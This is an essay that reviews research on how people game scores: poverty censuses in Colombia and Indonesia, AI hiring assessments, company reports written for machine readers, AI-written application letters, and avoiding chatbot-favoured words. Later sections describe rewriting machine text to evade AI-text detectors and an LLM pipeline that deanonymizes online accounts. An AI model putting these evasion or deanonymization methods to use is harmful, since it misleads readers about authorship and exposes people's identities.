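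If that works in reverse, a struggling borrower who games her score upward may become more likely to repay because her loan is cheaper. This would count as improvement under Miller and colleagues' definition, since the target itself rises. Any such effect was evidently too small for the young authorised users, who still defaulted more often than other people with the same starting score.

### A poverty score in Colombia

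Governments also use scores to decide who gets help. Many poor countries have no reliable records of income, so officials go door to door asking about housing, education and possessions. A formula then turns the answers into an estimate of how poor each family is. This gives families a reason to look poorer than they are, and a local politician may have a reason to help them do it.

Colombia began such a census in 1994. It scored families from 0, the poorest, to 100, and urban families at 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality conducted its own interviews and processed the data. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

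Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. From 1998, many more people scored just below the threshold of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until the census ended in 2003. National surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which asked similar questions but did not affect aid, showed no such gap. It is therefore unlikely that a change in the economy, or the formula itself, caused it.

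People seem to have altered mostly the answers rather than the totals. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, they got mostly the same totals, with the same jump at 47. They also looked for places where unusually many families had matching scores on all four parts of the index (utilities, housing, demographics and education) in the same month, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 percent scored below the threshold, compared with about half the population in the 1993 survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all of them scored 31, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker handled all their interviews.

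The 415,000 is a rough count. It probably includes some honest families who happened to resemble their neighbours, and it misses people who cheated in less obvious ways. Households lied too, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing children. But someone in the municipal office could have entered the same answers for 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on the same day, which those people could hardly have arranged themselves.

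Officials may have cheated to win votes. The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, and there are signs that it was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations, which would make cheating riskier. Before officials had the formula, they mainly relied on holding many interviews just before elections, when people still believed that an interview was enough to qualify. The evidence isn't experimental, since every municipality got the formula at about the same time, but the jump appeared exactly at the eligibility cutoff, soon after the people who processed the data learned how to produce it.

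### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia used a similar census and kept its formula secret. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues persuaded the government to vary the 2015 questionnaire, which went to 25 million households. The government asked families in a randomly chosen half of the provinces whether they owned a flat-screen television, and families in the other half how many rooms their house had. A second random draw determined whether families were asked about SIM cards or a modern toilet. Families could reasonably expect the same questions in the next census, so those asked about televisions had a reason not to buy one, or not to admit owning one.

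About six months later, a separate national survey asked everybody about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, people were 15 percent less likely to report owning one. A year later, the difference was gone. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

Television shops sold no fewer sets in those provinces. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that at least 96 percent of the fall in reported ownership came from changes in what people said rather than in what they owned. Phone company data showed no fall in the number of SIM cards either, though that estimate is less precise. The experiment compared only 34 provinces, so it could have missed small effects.

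The Indonesian result is much milder than the Colombian one, partly because Indonesian families knew less about the formula. Colombian officials had the formula and could work out which answers would bring a family below 47. Indonesian families knew the questions, but there were dozens, and they didn't know how much each one counted. Only a small group in Jakarta knew that the government never used the television question in its formula. In the phone experiment in Kenya, disclosing a rule likewise made its predictions worse.

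Lying was also harder for families than for municipal employees. A family has to deceive an interviewer who can see the house and may notice a television under a tarpaulin, and it gains at most one place in the programme. A municipal employee can lower thousands of scores by typing the same answers repeatedly, and a mayor may gain votes from each. In Indonesia the national statistics agency ran the census and other agencies decided who received aid, so the people filling in the forms had less to gain from a low score.

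Giving up a television is an even bigger sacrifice, and hardly anyone would do it for a small, uncertain chance of aid. People do change what they own when the rule is simple and they know what they stand to gain or lose. Britain once taxed houses by their windows, as a visible sign of wealth, and owners boarded them up.

Camacho and Conover looked at the scores that decided who got help, whereas Banerjee and colleagues looked at a later survey and at sales. Their experiment therefore can't show how many families lied in the census, where the temptation was greater, but it did detect false answers in the later survey, which had no influence on anyone's aid. Indonesia calculates its poverty rates from that survey, so a question on the census form made the country look slightly poorer in the survey for a while.

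## Performing for AI assessors in hiring

Indonesian families did not know how much a television counted, but they could see a question about one on the form. Someone recording a job interview for software to score may know only that an AI will assess her, so she has to guess what an AI would rate highly before she can decide how to present herself.

### What an AI assessor takes in

In a one-way video interview, the applicant answers standard questions on camera without an interviewer. Software analyses her words, voice and facial expressions and produces a score or ranking, which helps the employer decide whom to consider further. One platform's "affinity" score, out of 100, is meant to measure traits such as politeness, trustworthiness and compassion. A neural network calculates it from facial movements such as raised eyebrows. *When algorithms evaluate people* notes that applicants often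 get no feedback and no clear account of the criteria.

Equalture, a company in Rotterdam, has applicants play games. Developers of hiring algorithms often look for statistical patterns among a company's high-performing employees. *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI*, published in The Walrus, reports that the vendor Pymetrics does this. An applicant is unlikely to guess such a pattern. Language models can also grade written work against criteria in plain English, such as whether it is interesting.

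### The AI assessment effect

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. The studies found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect to be assessed by an AI rather than a human, which the paper calls the AI assessment effect. The table covers eight of the studies. The other four replicated Study 1 with small variations. In Studies 4 to 6, a lower number means a more analytical self-description.

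| Study | Participants | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 | Self-rating, from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 513 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| 1 | 513 | Intuitive approach, 1 to 7 | 4.20 | 4.82 |
| 2 | 1,166 | Reliance on thinking (1) or feeling (7) | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1,138 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 |
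| 4 | 1,789 | Ranks of analytical attributes, added up | 16 | 18 |
| 5a | 2,321 | Same | 18 | 20 |
| 5b | 2,370 | Same | 19 | 20 |
| 6 | 2,330 | Same | 18 | 20 |

In Study 1, people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and "I would go by what felt good to me". Those who expected an AI to assess them scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on the analytical statements and 0.43 lower on the intuitive ones. In the replications, the effect ranged from 0.22 to 0.72. In Study 2, which used a job application and a representative American sample, the effect was 0.30. The effect was stronger among younger people, but knowing more about AI made no significant difference.

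People can change one rating on a questionnaire without changing another, so Studies 4 to 6 used a ranking instead. Participants ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them, and the researchers truthfully told them that the ranking would help decide who joined a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if all four come last. The typical fall, from 20 to 18, was small, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones.

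Study 3 included a group who described themselves with no mention of assessment, the closest these studies come to natural behaviour. This group averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. People presented themselves as more analytical to both kinds of assessor, but the shift was more than twice as large for the AI. In exploratory measures, people facing an AI also described themselves as less creative and less inclined to take risks than people facing a human did.

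### The 27 percent

In Study 3, participants described their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart, and some faced a different kind of assessor the second time. Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6 out of 7 on the analytical scale. At that cut-off, 27 percent of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. A woman who rated herself 6.2 for the AI and 5.8 for the human would be one of them. The 27 percent figure depends on a cut-off the researchers chose themselves, though they report similar patterns at others.

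The article's main text doesn't give the share of people who would get the job only under a human assessor. Some must, because people rarely fill in the same questionnaire identically twice. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, assuming the scores follow bell curves, puts this share at about a tenth. If that is right, the pass rate rises by less than 20 percentage points.

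The figure also assumes that the employer keeps the same cut-off whatever the applicants do. An employer with ten places would have to raise the cut-off as more applicants passed it. Different people would then get the places only if some had shifted more than others.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI values analysis above intuition. In Study 1, people agreed much more strongly that an AI has this preference (5.79 out of 7) than that a human does (4.19), and those who believed it more also shifted more. This last link is only a correlation, so Goergen and colleagues tried to change the belief in Studies 5a and 5b.

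In Study 5a, one group had to write why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before they ranked their attributes. The typical total went from 18 back to 20, the same as for people facing a human. In Study 5b, the instructions called the belief a misjudgment and asked for a reason why the algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. This pushed the total to 21, so people presented themselves as less analytical than they did for a human.

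This is good evidence for the mechanism, though both studies have weaknesses. Many people quit when they reached the writing task. In Study 5a, 196 dropped out of the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, and those who stayed may have been more compliant. The wording in Study 5b came close to telling people which answer to give. Still, both results would be hard to explain if beliefs about the assessor played no part.

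People can adjust their behaviour for an AI assessor even when there isn't one. Before the experiments, Equalture surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had just played its games. Most suspected that an algorithm had assessed them, and those who suspected it more strongly tended to say they had adjusted their behaviour more. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.12, so suspicion accounted for between 1 and 2 percent of the variation in reported adjustment. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, the company's software doesn't use AI. The applicants weren't all wrong, though, because the survey asked about an algorithm, and even a simple scoring program is one.

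The borrowers, polygraph subjects and households in the earlier sections were mostly reacting to something the operator really measured. An applicant may be changing behaviour that the software doesn't measure, in which case her effort earns her nothing. The software's score may not suffer, but a recruiter who later watches the same video will get a distorted picture of her. If the job needs tact with patients, she will have hidden a quality the employer is looking for. In Study 4, the shift didn't depend on how analytical or intuitive people thought the position was.

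Experience may not correct such a belief. M-Shwari's customers could see their loan limits change and try to infer why, whereas a rejected applicant usually doesn't learn how the software assessed her. Few large companies make it easy to find out what their AI assesses, and applicants swap guesses in blogs and videos instead, according to the Goergen team's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) collected 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about AI interviews, and classified about a quarter of them under strategic self-presentation. These Reddit users are probably not typical applicants, but they share a lot of advice about systems whose workings hardly any of them can have seen.

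### Do people lie more to a machine?

Impression management is psychologists' term for how people try to control the way others see them. In an interview, it can be honest, such as stressing a real skill, or deceptive, such as inventing an accomplishment. Employers might hope that software would discourage the deceptive kind because it can't be flattered.

The first experiment on this supported them. In *Is anybody listening?*, Langer, König and Hemsing (2020) had 124 people, mostly German students, record spoken answers in a mock interview, and told half of them that software would evaluate the recordings. That half reported less deceptive impression management, gave shorter answers and felt they had fewer opportunities to perform.

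Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and colleagues found the opposite in *From Opacity to Transparency*. In their first experiment, 466 people recorded video answers for a fictional management job. On seven-point self-report scales, those who knew only that an AI would evaluate them scored 0.45 points higher for invention than those expecting a human, and 0.45 points lower for honest self-promotion. They also reported more stress. Lakhiwal told the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* that applicants seemed to be "throwing the kitchen sink at the situation". But the group given no explanation of the AI averaged only about 2 for invention, where 1 is the minimum, so most of them admitted to little or none.

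A second test used a real job. People who had completed a $3 writing task could apply by video for one of 100 places on a two-hour job paying $50, and 398 did. Applicants again invented more with an unexplained AI than with a human, by 0.42 points. This time, outside evaluators also compared each video with the applicant's earlier writing sample. They too saw more embellishment in the AI group (3.55 against 2.92), and they rated that group's interviews 0.41 standard deviations worse.

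Lakhiwal and colleagues have the stronger evidence, since they used larger samples, repeated the result with money at stake and didn't rely only on what people admitted. Still, the earlier result may be right for its setting. Students talking to an unseen program may have thought embellishment was pointless, while later applicants, facing a camera and a system they didn't understand, may have tried any tactic that might help. Yang, Zhang and Xie offer another explanation in *The Impact of AI Interviews on Candidates' Deceptive Impression Management*. In their scenario experiment with 200 people, an AI interviewer made people more inclined to deceive because they felt less guilty about it. If so, correcting people's beliefs about the criteria wouldn't remove the whole effect.

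The AI ratings did not detect the exaggeration. In the first experiment, the affinity score averaged 61.4 for people facing an unexplained AI and 56.8 for those expecting a human. The difference was only just statistically significant and, if anything, favoured the group that had invented more. This isn't surprising, because the score was based on facial movements and meant to measure agreeableness. When human evaluators saw AI scores next to the videos, they relied on the scores and discounted their own judgement, which had been the better guide to honesty.

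The University of Georgia's summary, that AI "can't tell when candidates exaggerate", is too general, because the study tested the scores of one platform. Suen, Hung and colleagues trained models to use applicants' facial expressions and head movements to spot deception that the applicants later admitted to. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant Is Selling and/or Lying*, they report that the models did much better than human interviewers. The paper shares two authors with the Georgia study. An employer could presumably buy such a detector, but applicants would then have a reason to practise controlling their expressions.

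### Telling candidates what is scored

European Union, Illinois and New York City rules require employers to be open about their use of AI in hiring. In most of these experiments, simply being told that an AI would assess them made people change their behaviour, so it would be useful to know whether telling them more helps.

Lakhiwal and colleagues tested this. In their first experiment, they told a third group that the AI would analyze facial expressions, verbal sentiment and keywords to rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. This group's reported invention, honest self-promotion and stress were statistically indistinguishable from those of people expecting a human evaluator. In the test with the real job, the explanation cut invention by 0.33 points. The same explanation about a human evaluator changed nothing, presumably because people already had a fair idea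 of what a human looks for.

The informed group's affinity score was 56.8, the same as for people expecting a human, so there is no sign that they raised it by smiling at the software they knew was reading their faces. But they had only just heard how the system worked and had no time to practise or be coached.

People can work differently for an AI judge even when they know the criteria. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), 208 online workers wrote captions for 20 pictures, all knowing that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Those who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions than those who expected a graduate student (251 characters against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). Their captions were worse for a given length, whether PhD students or a language model graded them. They also appeared nearly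 twice as likely to use outside tools, based mainly on how often they pasted text. The workers competed for bonuses only against others with the same kind of judge, so a belief that ChatGPT marks generously can't explain the difference.

Disclosure can also do harm, as when the phone users in Kenya learned the exact rule used to score them. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023), people who saw badly wrong algorithmic scores of themselves shifted their behaviour towards those scores. The best case for disclosure in hiring is therefore fairly narrow, because it rests on a broad and accurate description of what the system assesses, which can replace a wrong guess without showing applicants how to game the system. Goergen and colleagues recommend this kind of openness, but their studies had people argue against their beliefs and never gave them an employer's actual criteria.

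Some employers instead promise that a human will make the final decision. When Study 6 tested such a promise, the typical total was 19, halfway between those of the AI and human groups. Applicants may be right not to trust the promise, since evaluators in the Georgia study readily relied on AI scores.

### From mock applications to real ones

Most of the people in these studies were paid survey participants who imagined wanting a job. Goergen and colleagues' best field evidence is their pilot, in which freelancers on the website Upwork applied to plan a real event. The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, towards the low end of the range they found. But the researchers could not assign people to the two advertisements entirely at random. The application form also asked freelancers to convince "the artificial intelligence" or "the recruiter" before asking how analytical they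 were, and few employers mention the assessor so directly.

Higher stakes could make the effect larger or smaller. Someone who badly wants a job has more reason to guess what the assessor likes, but also more reason to prepare properly and to worry about a reference check. When Lakhiwal and colleagues tripled the bonus for a good interview from $4 to $12, reported invention hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring, but even the larger bonus is tiny compared with a salary.

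The results probably carry over better to questionnaires and interviews than to tests of skill, because it's easier to call oneself logical than to play a reasoning game more logically. The experiments make it likely that real applicants present themselves differently for an AI, but they don't show how much this changes who gets hired or how well those people work. Lakhiwal and colleagues invited 100 applicants to do the $50 job, designing a flyer for a solar-powered charger. They didn't include the flyers in the study, so we can't tell from it whether the applicants who embellished for the AI made worse ones.

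## Writing for machine readers

Managers who write American company reports can look up some of what investors' software measures, while job applicants facing a camera usually have to guess what the software assessing them measures. In 2011, two finance researchers published a list of words that investors' software soon began to count against companies.

### Company reports

Public companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the market regulator, which posts them online. No investor could read them all, so many funds use software to read them. One simple method is to count negative words. The hidden fact is the state of the business, and the signal is the share of negative words.

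Analysts used to take their negative words from a general dictionary compiled at Harvard, but almost three quarters of those words are usually harmless in finance. "Liability", for example, is a poor clue to trouble in a document where every company lists its liabilities. The 2011 Loughran-McDonald list, named after its compilers, contains words that are bad news in a financial text. It became the leading list for this kind of software, and managers could read it too.

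Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, treated the new list's publication as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can analyze much like an experiment. If managers were writing for software, words on the list should have become rarer after 2011, mainly at companies with many machine readers, while words that only the Harvard dictionary calls negative should not have. Using the regulator's download logs, the researchers counted any IP address that fetched the filings of more than 50 companies in a day as a machine reader. The heaviest users included Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade by algorithm.

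Until 2011, use of the two kinds of words moved in parallel at companies with many machine downloads and companies with few. After 2011, each additional standard deviation of machine downloads was associated with an extra fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of words on the new list. This is about 5 percent of the average share, or ten fewer negative words in a text of 10,000. Harvard's negative words did not become rarer, and in the stricter comparison they became slightly more common, which suggests that some writers replaced listed words with unlisted synonyms. "Restatement", "declined" and "misstatement" were among the words whose use fell most. Across all companies, use of the ten words with the largest percentage falls dropped by 10 to 35 percent.

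The experiment has two weaknesses. The list had circulated in draft since 2009, though few people cited it before 2011. Companies with many machine downloads also tend to be larger, and their advisers may have heard of the list sooner. But the researchers adjusted for many differences between companies, and the pattern recurred with a different technology. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that can classify whole sentences. Companies with more AI-equipped shareholders then reduced their use of sentences that BERT rates as negative more than other companies did.

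Companies about to raise money avoided the listed words more. Here too, the possible consequences of manipulation mattered. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided the words less, presumably because a misleading report can end up in court.

Some managers also prepare their speech for software. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues collected 43,462 recordings of calls in which managers discuss results with investors, and used software to rate the managers' voices. At companies with one standard deviation more machine downloads, managers sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive. They also sounded more excited, but this link was much weaker. Adjusting for how far earnings had beaten forecasts barely changed the results. This part of the study has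 no equivalent of the 2011 list, so it can't show that managers changed how they spoke because of the software. The researchers also had to assume that the investors who download filings in bulk are the ones who analyse calls.

What investors lost is harder to determine. The count of negative words predicted share returns less well after 2011, as it would if managers had gamed it, but Cao and colleagues point out that trading signals often fade after publication. Some of the adaptation was useful, since companies with more machine readers also filed reports with tables and numbers that software could extract more easily.

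### Application letters

A signal can also lose its value when nobody is trying to deceive a machine. On Freelancer.com, a website where people hire freelancers for short jobs, each applicant sends a price and a short letter. Employers read the letters themselves, but the letters became less useful as a signal because of software the applicants used.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023, the website where the jobs were posted gave some paying members a button that writes an application letter from the job description and the member's profile.

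Before that, a letter that fitted the job was evidence that the applicant had read the description and thought about it. Applicants spent only a minute and a half on average reading the description and writing the letter. But the same person wrote a better-fitting letter when she spent longer on it, and freelancers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long applicants had spent, so the letter's fit served as a proxy. This is signalling in Spence's sense, because good letters took abler freelancers less effort.

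To measure the signal, Galdin and Silbert had a language model give each letter 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions are about tailoring, such as whether the applicant understands the goal of the task, and four are about general quality, such as clear English. Tailoring counts double, but a letter gets no points for it if it is nearly identical to another by the same applicant. The researchers rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

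They then estimated how an applicant's chance of getting the job depended on the letter's score, the bid, the applicant's reputation and other things the employer could see. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, but by 2024 that figure had fallen to $14.85. The dollar values per point in the table come from the same estimates.

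| | January 2021 to November 2022 | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of one point | about $9.20 | about $3.30 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job per point | 1.7 percentage points | none |

The value of a single point fell by almost two thirds. The fall per standard deviation was smaller because the scores had spread out. The letters differed more than before, not less as one might have expected from AI, but the differences no longer meant much.

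Employers seem to have noticed quickly. A letter that scored three points higher used to raise an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30 to 40 percent. This advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT appeared and fell to about 10 percent after the website added its button.

Employers had good reason to lose interest, because a better letter no longer predicted a five-star job. The later sample of hired freelancers is smaller (1,659 against 8,185) but large enough to rule out an effect of the old size. The time applicants spent still predicted success almost as well as before. Careful freelancers were still applying, but employers could no longer identify them by their letters. Letters written with the website's button averaged 11.88 points, more than twice the old average, and among these, the ones that took longer scored lower.

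This compares two periods, and other things changed between them. For example, the average job drew 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29 before. But the same freelancers' scores rose sharply just when the button arrived, so the button is a likely cause.

A good programmer who would have written a good letter herself might press the button just to save a minute. A careless applicant who presses it gets a letter that looks just as attentive. The button has removed the difference in effort that made the letter informative. Some applicants surely did want to look more careful than they were, but the signal would have degraded even if everyone had pressed the button only to save time, and not as a countermeasure.

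Galdin and Silbert also estimated who would be hired if letters carried no information. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the letters, so that employers had to choose by price, reputation and other visible facts. In this simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

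Reputation and the other visible facts explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, so they were a poor substitute for the letters. More capable freelancers also tended to need higher pay to take a job, which put them at a disadvantage once price mattered more. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired worse workers but paid them less.

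The simulation is an extreme case, because employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight. It also leaves out any replacement they might adopt, such as a short test. The model estimates ability from people's bids and the effort they put into their letters, so a good programmer who puts little effort into letters counts as less able. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact percentages.

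### What happened to "delve"

Once machines could write letters and essays, teachers and editors wanted to know which texts were machine-written. An AI-text detector estimates this from the text alone. Many readers do the same without software by looking for words that ChatGPT overuses.

"Delve" is the most famous of these words. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that their use often grew by more than 3,000 percent in science and technology fields. Papers that used one of the words also became more likely to use others. The correlation between "underscore" and "delve", for example, rose from 0.02 in 2022 to 0.31 in 2024.

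In March and April 2024, several groups of researchers published papers naming words that ChatGPT favours. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked such words in the abstracts of 1.3 million scientific papers posted to an online archive since 2018. From April 2024, "delve", "intricate" and other well-known examples became less common. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, although Geng and Trotta had named both in a paper that spring. Fewer people had cited that paper than the others, and such ordinary words rarely make readers suspicious.

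Another group attributed the decline to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that, and think it more likely that the words had acquired a bad reputation. The dates support them, though GPT-4o may have contributed later. Word counts alone can't show how writers avoided the words. Writers may have edited them out, or asked the chatbot to leave them out. When Geng and Trotta told a smaller OpenAI model to avoid four of the words, it used them less but didn't drop them completely.

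Counting words can still show roughly how much AI is affecting a large body of writing. "Is" and "are" have become rarer in abstracts as AI use has grown, and hardly anyone would think to put them back. But you can tell very little from word counts about who wrote a particular abstract. Researchers now also examine stylistic habits that are harder to remove than a single word. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies the rise of antithesis, which sets one phrase against its opposite, in papers on language processing.

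### A warning about detection

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether the threat of detection changes how people write with a chatbot. Twenty-one people, mostly from his own network, wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54.13 percent of the time.

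Tabach calculates that chance would rarely produce such a gap. But the calculation treats all 1,999 choices as independent, although they concern only 41 texts and many come from the same judges. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked their two texts as human 72 and 76 percent of the time. Without this writer, the figure for warned writers falls to about 52 percent, which would not be statistically significant even by Tabach's test.

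The warned writers typically spent almost two minutes longer on each piece. Yet most people in both groups pasted in the chatbot's text nearly word for word, and the two groups' texts did not clearly differ in vocabulary, sentence length or other measured features. Nothing happened to anyone whose text looked machine-made, so the writers had little reason to try harder. The experiment's design would be useful for a larger study, but its results are weak evidence that warnings change what people write.

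### Rewriting tools

A person who wants to hide AI use no longer has to know which words to avoid. Language models can reword machine-written text to get it past AI-text detectors, just as they can reword a false story to get it past a lie detector.

Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, had a chatbot rewrite 991 AI-generated answers, each time after showing it a sample by one of 55 essayists, journalists, scientists and novelists. On a commercial detector made by QuillBot, the scores clustered at 100 percent AI before rewriting and at 0 afterwards. The study covers one detector and one rewriting system, and it doesn't establish that the rewritten answers kept their original meaning.

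Other detectors may be harder to evade. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four and found that one, Pangram, almost never misclassified human or AI text. Its performance changed little on text run through StealthGPT, a tool sold for making AI text look human, while the other detectors' results varied from case to case. This doesn't contradict the QuillBot result, because the two studies used different detectors and rewriting methods. Neither study shows how well Pangram would detect rewrites that imitate a particular author, and the Pangram result dates from August 2025, so newer tools may evade it better.

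Machine text that successfully passes as human could also make later detectors less accurate. TechRadar's *AI vocabulary is creeping into research written under human names* reports a concern that rewritten machine text is entering the scientific record as human work. Developers who use that record as a source of human writing would then train their detectors on mislabeled text.

### Honest writers

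Even a very accurate detector can give honest people reason to worry. Jabarian and Imas use a strict limit of one false accusation per 200 human-written texts, and only Pangram met it without missing much AI text. At that limit, a university that checks 100,000 human-written essays a year could wrongly flag 500.

*Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a YouGov poll in which three quarters of British students who use AI said they felt stressed about false accusations. Studiosity, which sells student support services, paid for the poll. The figure leaves out students who never use AI, and students who feel stressed don't necessarily write differently.

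Some people do write differently, though. Gabriella Graham, an archaeology student in Canada, likes semicolons but told the student newspaper The Cord that she wonders how much longer she will feel comfortable using them (*AI Suspicion Shapes Student Writing Habits at Laurier University*). Jashraj Grewal, an English student, says in the same article that he is "much more hesitant to try and experiment". TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student who had always done her own writing but began running her drafts through AI tools to see whether they would be flagged. Another student subscribed to several AI services after a false accusation so that he could study how detection works. Pal (2026) reports in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* that writers outside universities are rethinking their vocabulary, sentence structure and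 punctuation.

These stories show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is or how much it worsens the writing. A better test would compare essays by the same honest students in courses with and without a detector.

The student who simplifies her prose is using a countermeasure, but she wants the detector to classify her correctly. Her caution can make things worse for other honest writers. If most honest people stop using "delve", a larger share of its remaining uses comes from chatbots. The honest writers who still use it then look more suspicious and have more reason to drop it too. Once people who use AI also learn to remove the word, it is almost useless for detection, and everyone has given up using it.

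Teachers also lose information about what their students can do. A student who avoids ambitious sentences for fear of being flagged by a detector shows her teacher less of her ability, even if the detector correctly clears her. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher who enforced a policy against AI misuse writes that it is unclear whether enforcement reduced cheating or taught students to hide it better. An unprecedented number of students dropped the courses in the first week, after hearing the policy. The teacher now plans to rely less on written work.

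## Self-censorship and coded language online

The students who gave up semicolons feared that software would label their work machine-written. Software can infer many other things from ordinary writing, including where the writer lives, what she earns and, increasingly, who she is. People who know this can say less, use coded language or try to disguise their writing style.

### What ordinary posts give away

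*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how well language models guess personal attributes from text. In one example, a commuter complains online about an intersection where she always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn. She doesn't say where she lives, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city. The researchers read 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling attributes such as age, income, location and relationship status. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models tested. Its first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time overall, from 62.5 percent for income to 97.8 percent for sex.

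GPT-4's 85 percent score shows that it could nearly match careful human readers when a user's posts contained clues. The researchers estimate that it did so at a hundredth of the cost. The score doesn't mean that GPT-4 could guess 85 percent of the facts about a random user, because the researchers kept only the labels they were fairly sure of, about two of the eight attributes per profile. They had also inferred these labels from the posts without checking them with the users.

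Removing obvious clues from posts only partly protected against inference. Staab and colleagues ran the posts through a commercial tool that deletes details such as places, ages and organisations. The tool would delete "Melbourne" but leave a mention of a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre associated with the city. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 percent. Its accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent on the attributes that labellers had found easiest, but only from 78 to 64 percent on those that took some reasoning.

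### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the people behind online posts. In their main method, a language model first summarises what a person's posts reveal, such as jobs, hobbies and past homes. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers and finds the candidates with the most similar lists. A model then reads this shortlist and picks the most likely match or declines to choose. Finally, the software gives each guess a confidence score, so that the operator can keep only the highest-scoring ones.

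The researchers took users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then tried to match the accounts to the profiles again. They also split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. For ethical reasons, they did not attack truly anonymous accounts on either site. In the first row of the table, an AI agent searched the web instead of a fixed list of candidates.

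| Task | People sought | Candidates | Share of guesses that were right | Share of people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user | 338 | Open web | 90% | 67% |
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 99% | 45% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 99% | About a third |
| Match film reviews in different Reddit forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% |

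In the LinkedIn task, an older technique that researchers had used to identify people in supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings found only 0.1 percent of people. When the operator accepted one wrong guess in ten, the new method found 68 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000, so a larger crowd gave surprisingly little protection. The web-searching agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

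The first two rows probably overstate the danger to someone with a secret, because people who link an account to their CV don't mind being found. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases. It may not, because every person sought in the three matching tasks was among the candidates. A real investigator will often look for someone who isn't there, and can then find only a wrong name or nothing.

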